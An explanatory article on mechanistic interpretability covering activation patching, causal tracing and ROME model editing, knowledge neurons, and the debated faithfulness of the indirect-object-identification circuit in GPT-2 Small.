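# Mechanistic interpretability claims that were later weakened, revised or contradicted

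## What a mechanistic claim says and how it can fail

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, which is stored in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers called weights. Researchers look inside a trained network for parts that seem to do a recognisable job, such as detecting a curve in a picture or copying a name from earlier in a sentence, and then run experiments to test whether they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from studies of image networks in the 2010s, through a research programme on "circuits" in 2020, to work on today's language models.

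Later experiments contradicted or narrowed several of the best-known findings, and some of these corrections drew rebuttals. Many of the disputes are about whether an experiment's measurements support what its authors or readers concluded from them.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it produces a score for every token that might come next. A final step converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

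Each token starts out as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write it as the starting vector plus the output of every attention and MLP block so far. A normalisation step also rescales the vector along the way, so this sum is approximate. Because the residual stream is roughly a sum, researchers can ask how much a single component contributed to it.

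The layers contain two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to combine the values into a single update to the residual stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons.

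An activation is any value a network computes between input and output. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour.

### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand sentences with singular subjects and a thousand with plural ones, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Activations also have so many dimensions that a probe can learn an accidental pattern in the dataset instead. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recommend using probes only to generate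 hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses with intervention experiments.

Ablation, the crudest of those experiments, removes a component's contribution to test how the network's behavior changes. The three usual methods are zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero; mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset; and resample ablation, which replaces it with its value on another input. The choice of method can affect the result. Suppose a component's output always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, depending on the grammar of the sentence. Zeroing it removes the grammar signal but also the constant 5. Later layers received roughly 5 throughout training, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to grammar. Mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes the variation. Resampling can replace 5.2 with 4.8, a value the component does produce.

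Activation patching builds on resampling. In the standard example, from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher wants to know which parts of a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on that prompt (the clean one) and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted one), overwrites one component's activation with the saved one during this run, and checks how the answer changes. Repeating this for every component shows where in the model the landmark affects the answer.

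The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". To compare components, researchers express the effect as a share of the gap between the two runs:

share recovered = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

In an invented example, the clean run gives logits of 14 for "Rome" and 10 for "Paris", a difference of +4. The corrupted run gives 9 and 11, a difference of −2. Patching one MLP layer changes these to 11.5 and 10.5, a difference of +1. The patch recovers (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the gap.

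A different patch might simply damage the model, so that both logits drop to 8. The difference is then 0, and the formula gives 2/6, so a third of the gap counts as "recovered" even though the logit for "Rome" went down. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and advise looking at the individual logits too, though they still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Probabilities, for instance, can distort the size of an effect, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation of an experiment.

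The direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) shows which ones the behaviour needs. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if A and B are both correct. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, so denoising finds only C, while noising finds all three. If C needs only one of the two, the situation reverses, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B is still correct. Real models contain arrangements of this second kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when a researcher disables the head that normally performs a task. In one study, the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost effect. A component can therefore seem minor under ablation even if it produces most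 of the effect in an undisturbed run.

Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that distinguish the two politicians, but not the ones that make the answer a country, since those behave the same in both runs. The result also may not hold for kinds of prompts the researcher didn't try.

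### Four claims that sound alike

Papers in this field make claims of at least four strengths, often in similar words. The weakest is that a component contains certain information. The second is that the component affects the output. The third is that the network normally does the computation in that component, and the strongest is that the network runs the particular algorithm the researchers describe.

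*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-number example that distinguishes the first three. It is easiest to follow as a grammar task in which a network has to continue "The keys" with "are" and "The key" with "is". The network's activation consists of three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. A total of 1 gives "are" and a total of 0 gives "is".

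| | After "The keys" | After "The key" | Part of the output sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Number 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Number 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |

A probe on number 1 would separate plural from singular perfectly, but number 1 has no effect on the output. Setting number 2 to 1 after "The key" changes the output from "is" to "are". But number 2 stays at zero on these sentences unless someone intervenes, so the network normally uses number 3, not number 2, to choose the verb.

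Their example stops there, but getting from the location to the algorithm takes one more step. Suppose a researcher has correctly picked out number 3 and says the network computes it by finding the verb's subject and checking whether it is plural. The results of patching number 3 between "The keys" and "The key" fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if the network just checked the nearest noun. Testing the network on "The keys to the cabinet" would distinguish the two explanations, because the first predicts "are" and the second predicts "is".

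Real networks show such gaps too. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for attention heads that handle simple tasks, such as adding clock times, in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, Qwen, ablating a set of five heads badly damaged performance on the time problems, a classifier could read task information off the heads, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Few researchers would require more evidence before assigning the head a role in time arithmetic. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. If it carried the instruction to add, the answer should have shifted towards the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from another subtraction problem, so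 the patch was carrying something about the prompt in general. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and does not conclude that no head anywhere carries such an instruction. A head that fails the test might also still take part in addition, but in a way that works only in its original context.

Even a successful edit needs the right comparison. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer, then asked each model to explain its choice. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted almost perfectly which option the sentence had named (R² of 0.95). Edits along that direction had a larger effect than edits along a matched random one, which suggests that the model uses this direction. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels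 reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, a problem that the comparison with a random direction would not have revealed.

A researcher who finds that a component affects a network's output must make several assumptions to claim that the network carries out the behaviour there. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for patching: the chosen components cover every route to the behaviour, the patch does not activate a route that is normally idle, and the score measures the behaviour in question. None of the ten papers they audited had a section setting out its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They report the same absence in a further thirty papers, but this is weaker evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section was very unlikely to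 appear.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are stricter about necessity. They treat the claim that a component was necessary as a claim about what would have happened on that particular prompt without it, which average effects over many prompts do not establish. Experimenters can rerun a network on the same prompt with a single change, but they must still decide what else to hold fixed. If a backup head takes over after an ablation, whether the first head counts as "necessary" depends on whether the experimenter let the backup respond.

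### Refuted, narrowed, reframed, contested

Four things can happen to a published claim when a later test goes against it. For example, a paper might claim that a certain attention head chooses between "are" and "is" by finding the subject of the sentence.

- The claim is refuted if it is shown to be false: on "The keys to the cabinet" the head follows "cabinet".
- It is narrowed if it holds over a smaller range than the authors gave: the head finds the subject in short sentences and fails in long ones.
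- It is reframed if the measurements stand but another description fits them better: the head lowers the score of the wrong verb and does nothing for the right one.
- It is contested if the dispute is still open: one group zeroes the head and finds it essential, another resamples it and finds it dispensable, and neither accepts the other's method.

A failed test does not by itself refute a claim. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed control shows only that the claim is "not established", because the network might use the information through a different direction, a nonlinear code or components outside the tested set. Refuting the claim requires evidence that the network works in some other way. A claim that has only lost its support remains contested as long as people defend it.

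Later studies can also change the verdict on a claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism, and a third study that later found both partly right. Sharkey and colleagues think the underlying habit is common: researchers treat a hypothesis about what a component does as a conclusion before anyone has tested it properly.

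### The claim as published and the claim as repeated

A paper might report that one head contributes to verb agreement in one small model, on sentences built from a few templates. Two years later, people may be saying that language models have a grammar head. An experiment on a different kind of sentence can refute this broader claim without contradicting the original one. To tell which claim a correction applies to, readers have to check the paper's original wording, including its caveats.

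Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens measured this kind of drift across the sciences in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) by matching about 13 million citing sentences with the findings they cite. They found that when one paper reports a result loosely, later papers that cite both it and the original tend to report the original loosely too, which they call a telephone effect. They also point to a check of 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals, about 19 percent of which left out crucial nuance or misrepresented the source. The best-known case is a short 1980 letter on opioid use among hospital inpatients. By 2017 it had been cited more than 600 times, often as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe, and fewer than a fifth of the citing papers mentioned the hospital setting. None of these figures is about interpretability, and the 13 million comparisons rest on a language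 model's estimate of how closely two sentences agree.

Some of the overstatement in interpretability starts in the papers themselves. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what each claim's method could show. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, typically because a paper used a verb like "encodes" for the result of a probe, or wrote "the circuit" when the experiment had found one circuit without showing that it was the only one. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings, and their count depends on how they ranked the verbs. Specialists may well take "encodes" to mean only that a probe could recover the information, but readers outside the field will probably take it to mean that the network uses the information, and repeat the claim in that sense.

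## Whether finding where a fact is stored tells you where to edit it

GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so training must have stored that association somewhere in its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the location using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They then rewrote facts by editing the weights at the location they identified, and took the success of the edits as support for it. Other researchers have since reproduced the tracing result in several newer models, but the inference from tracing to editing has held up much less well.

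### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues split a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in downtown) and an object (Seattle). To trace the fact, they patch activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. They corrupt the prompt by adding noise rather than by naming a different landmark.

In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. They then repeat this run, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the residual stream with its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that single state carried enough information about the subject to bring the answer back. They do this for every token and every layer, and record two quantities:

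total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. This site was a new finding, while a second strong site, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, was expected because the prediction is computed from there. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately at the last token of the subject's name, recovering up to 6.6 points with the MLPs and 1.6 with attention.

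They then restored clean states while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so those states had been acting through the MLPs above them. The effect of restoring states in higher layers depended little on the MLPs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern.

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs receive an encoding of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

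Tracing restores activations, though, whereas a claim about where a fact is stored is about weights. The state at layer 15 contains whatever all the earlier layers have written, so a large effect there shows that the information has arrived by layer 15, but not which layers' weights supplied it. Meng and colleagues therefore wanted a test on the weights themselves.

### The rank-one edit

The test was an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes only the second matrix of one MLP, W, which converts the list of neuron activations, k, into an update to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which k is a key that identifies the subject and the output Wk is a value that contains what the layer adds about that subject. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME replaces W with a new matrix W′ that returns a new value v\* for the Space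 Needle's key k\* and nearly the old values for every other key.

The key is easy to get. The researchers run the model on the subject's name after various snippets of random text and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. The value takes a search. Gradient descent looks for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The edit itself is then a single formula:

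W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which keys tend to occur and how they overlap. When W′ is multiplied by k\*, the added term equals v\* − Wk\*, so the output is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. The added matrix is one column times one row (hence "rank-one"), so the edit is closely related mathematically to patching a single direction in activation space.

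ROME worked well. Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false statements called CounterFact and tested ROME on 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on nearly every edited prompt and on 96.4 percent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on the edited prompts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine.

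To connect the edits to the tracing, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested ROME at each combination of layer and token. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. The paper said this suggested an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". It also acknowledged that ROME edited one fact at a time and was not intended as a practical tool. Edits worked in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". A successor method, MEMIT, spreads changes over several neighbouring MLP layers and can edit many facts at once.

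### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The peaks at layer 15 for tracing and layer 18 for editing are averages over many facts. They can be close even if the tracing result for a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around each layer, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. They then edited the same fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

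ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The edits still worked on those facts. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse on facts that traced more strongly to that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

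Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8 percent.

The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, but most of that variance probably comes from edits failing at layer 28, the last layer. The average score was above 96 percent at every other tested layer, which left little failure for any measure to predict. Scores on paraphrased prompts leave more to predict, but even there tracing added only 2.4 points to the 27.9 percent of variance explained by the choice of layer. The high success rate at almost every layer is, if anything, the more damaging result, because an edit that works nearly everywhere cannot show that the fact is stored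 in one particular place.

The finding held when Hase and colleagues used another dataset, replaced GPT-J with GPT-2 XL, zeroed activations instead of restoring them, changed the window size, or traced only at the last token of the subject. They also looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing had the best chance of being useful, and found that it added 0.2 points.

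Knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for deleting it, or for some other edit that more closely resembles tracing, than for overwriting it. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks with four editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five). The table uses their example, a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. For each task, it gives the most that tracing added, with any of the methods, to the variance explained by the choice of layer.

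| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

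Only fact forcing showed a clear link between tracing results and editing success. Hase and colleagues designed this edit to copy the conditions of tracing, and nobody needs to perform it in practice. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing result to choose a layer.

They suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the layers where the fact is stored. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable. If they are, a successful edit at one middle layer does not show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

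### Knowledge neurons

In 2022 Dai and colleagues reported that a relational fact depends on a much smaller part of the model, a handful of MLP neurons that they called knowledge neurons. To find them, they raised each neuron's activation in turn from zero to its actual value, in small steps, and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded along the way. Neurons that scored highly across many phrasings of the fact counted as its knowledge neurons. When they set these neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely and other outputs barely changed.

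Niu, Liu and colleagues ran the same search on grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, and tested it on sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. The search returned one neuron for the plural words and another for the singular ones, and by their measures these were about as localised as neurons for facts. The search finds few neurons partly because it adjusts its threshold until between two and five remain.

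Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely too. It also suppressed "scattered", which tends to appear before plural nouns but can grammatically precede a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron follows word co-occurrence rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the agreement neurons also had little effect on the model's final choices, overturning at most 5.2 percent of its predictions. For facts, an earlier evaluation by Yao and colleagues found that knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons do affect probabilities, but these results give little reason to say that they store facts.

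Niu and colleagues also tested ROME. After an edit that changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made a lawyer the person to see for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They infer that MLPs hold patterns of token expression that should not be called knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already described the first failure, and it counts only against a broader claim than theirs. The toothache failure is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the edit is tied to particular wording. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reported a similar result in 2025. The edited model tended to answer "Y" whether the researchers had inserted "X is Y" or "X is not Y", and whether they then asked about "X is" or "X is not".

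### Whether a successful edit is evidence of location

Hase and colleagues showed that tracing does not predict where edits succeed. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked more generally how much evidence a successful edit provides about location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Li and colleagues had already trained a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and made the model more truthful by adding a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs.

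Wang and Veitch first repeated the edit with 16 randomly chosen heads. These did much worse than the probed heads, and in many of the draws the edit had no noticeable effect. Taken alone, this result suggests that the probed heads were special.

But the edit and the choice of heads came from the same activation statistics, so a head with a poor probe also received a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained a small adjustment, restricted to the chosen heads, to raise the probability of truthful answers over untruthful ones. Adjusting the 16 probed heads worked about as well as adjusting the whole model, but adjusting random heads often worked just as well. They then sampled 24 heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was enough. None of the five had an accurate probe, and because there were five, a successful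 edit at one head does not show that the model stores truthfulness only there.

The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on the text the model generates. Truthfulness is also a broad disposition, so a single fact might behave differently. But the same logic applies to ROME. ROME finds its value vector by searching for an output at the chosen location that will produce the new answer, so a successful edit shows that the location can control the answer. To show that the model normally gets the answer from there, researchers need other evidence, such as a much worse result from an equally thorough search at another location.

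### Two replies in defence of localisation

Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact during a run, and that this is a separate question from where an engineer should intervene to change the fact. On this view, a tracing result can be correct but useless for choosing which layer to edit. They accept that a successful edit then no longer confirms a tracing result, although many localisation studies have relied on that kind of confirmation. Niu and colleagues agree about tracing but reject the conclusion that better mechanistic understanding may not help with editing. They think the problem is looking only at MLPs.

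Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation does help with editing if researchers find the components that look up a fact. Causal tracing may miss these because it scores components by their effect on the final output, which favours those that extract the fact and format it as an answer. If an edit disables only the extraction, the fact remains in the model, which can still retrieve it another way.

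They tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained probes to name the sport from each layer's activations, and identified the lookup layers as those where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. They then fine-tuned the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. One version changed only the lookup layers and another changed only the components chosen by causal tracing, with the same number of trainable parameters. Both learned the new answers, but only the lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions to a meaningful degree. Finally, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20 percent for the models edited at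 the lookup layers.

Guo and colleagues also confirm Hase and colleagues' doubts, since edits guided by tracing and similar output-based methods often did no better than updating the whole model. Their positive result has more limited evidence behind it, because the relearning test was informative on only one of their tasks. On the others, the models relearned either too easily or not at all. They also found the lookup layers by hand, with a different procedure for each dataset.

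The two papers can both be right, because they measure success differently. Hase and colleagues scored the model's answers right after the edit, so an override passes even if the old fact is still in the weights. Guo and colleagues checked whether the old fact came back, a test an override would probably fail.

### A model with a known location

None of these studies could check its answer against the truth, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out that using one localisation method to grade another is circular, since it measures only whether the two agree. They built models in which the location is known. During further training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they inserted the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only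 the 5 percent of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group.

Boglioni and colleagues then used existing unlearning methods to remove the details about some of the people. The methods suppressed the right outputs but changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the true location, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the same attacks. This is good evidence that knowing a fact's correct location would be useful. It doesn't show that ordinary facts have such a location, because the researchers forced these details into scattered individual weights, and normal training has no such restriction.

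Recent studies of ordinary models support the average tracing pattern more than the precise location of any one fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them. The traced layer for a single fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt. This example covers only one fact and three prompts, but someone choosing a single layer to edit would get a different answer from each prompt.

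Some developers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) does so for six model configurations and treats the tracing results as a sign of highly localised storage. As a rough guide, tracing can work better than a poor default. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing traced layers with editing the last three layers of one multimodal model. Tracing raised success on the edited prompts from 94.8 to 95.2 percent, and the score on a finer test of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the generalisation score to 76.3. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) picks layers from gradients instead of tracing.

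### What is left of the claim

It still holds that, on average, MLPs in the early-to-middle layers of the models traced so far play a large part in turning a subject's name into information about the subject, and those layers are a sensible default for an edit. Hase and colleagues refuted the claim that tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it, at least for the short English prompts and two models they used, and no later study has successfully defended that claim. Researchers still disagree about whether a fact is stored in a small part of the weights at all.

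Meng and colleagues also edited at other layers, but they compared only the average results. They still needed to edit a single fact at a layer where that fact's tracing effect is weak, searching as thoroughly for the best edit there as at the favoured layer.

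## How much of a behaviour the indirect-object circuit explains

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". This model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and is a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain each step between the names in the prompt and the name in the prediction. This was a larger goal than that of causal tracing, which is used to find where a model stores one piece of information.

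The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The opening clause names two people, the main clause repeats one of them (the subject, John), and the model has to supply the other (the indirect object, Mary). The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The measure doesn't compare the names with other words, and the average probability of the right name was only 49 percent.

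### The 26 heads

Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads in GPT-2 Small carry out these steps.

| Class of head | Number | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write down its position |
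| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also signals the repeat and its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pick up this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' work if someone ablates the name movers |

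Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along its connections to a chosen destination. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They took the replacement activations from prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name repeated.

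They also tested what individual heads do. When they simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they separated two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position. They patched in outputs from prompts that altered one signal or both, and found that a simple sum fits the results well:

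logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each variable is 1 if the patched signal matches the original prompt and −1 if it indicates the other name. The identity variable is 0 if the signal refers to an unrelated name. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity, so the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first appeared. The position signal was later the test case in a dispute over subspace patching.

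The circuit covers only the attention part of the computation. Wang and colleagues disclosed that they left the MLPs running in all their main experiments. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they set every head outside the circuit to its average output on the three-name prompts, taking a separate average for each template. These averages preserve the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

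- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every set of heads K in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

A circuit with missing parts can pass a test of faithfulness but fail a test of completeness. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, each sufficient alone, and a researcher finds only one. The circuit is faithful because that route gives the right answer. But if the researcher removes the route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still answers correctly.

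The IOI circuit's score fell short of the model's by 0.46, or 13 percent, hence the often-quoted figure of 87 percent faithfulness. On minimality, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value for some choice of K. The completeness results were mixed. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

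"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. This circuit missed the model's score by only 0.1, making it more faithful than the full 26-head circuit, but removing heads at random easily showed that it was incomplete. The paper states that the full circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

### What the 87 percent depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and changed the way of scoring it. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, at the token positions outside the circuit, using averages over about seven prompts per template. Each of these choices affected the score:

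- Ablating individual connections (edges) between components instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, including those where the circuit uses a head, lowered it.
- Averaging over more of the three-name prompts raised it.
- Prompts that begin "John and Mary" scored higher than prompts that begin "Mary and John", when John is the repeated name.

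The order of the arithmetic matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gives a higher figure. Here is an invented case with two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 80% or 125% |

The ratio of the averages is 2/2.5, or 80 percent, and the average of the two percentages is 125 percent. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that the circuit's preference is half the model's on one prompt and twice the model's on the other.

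Scores for individual prompts in the real data also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this large can arise when the model gives the two names almost equal probability, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

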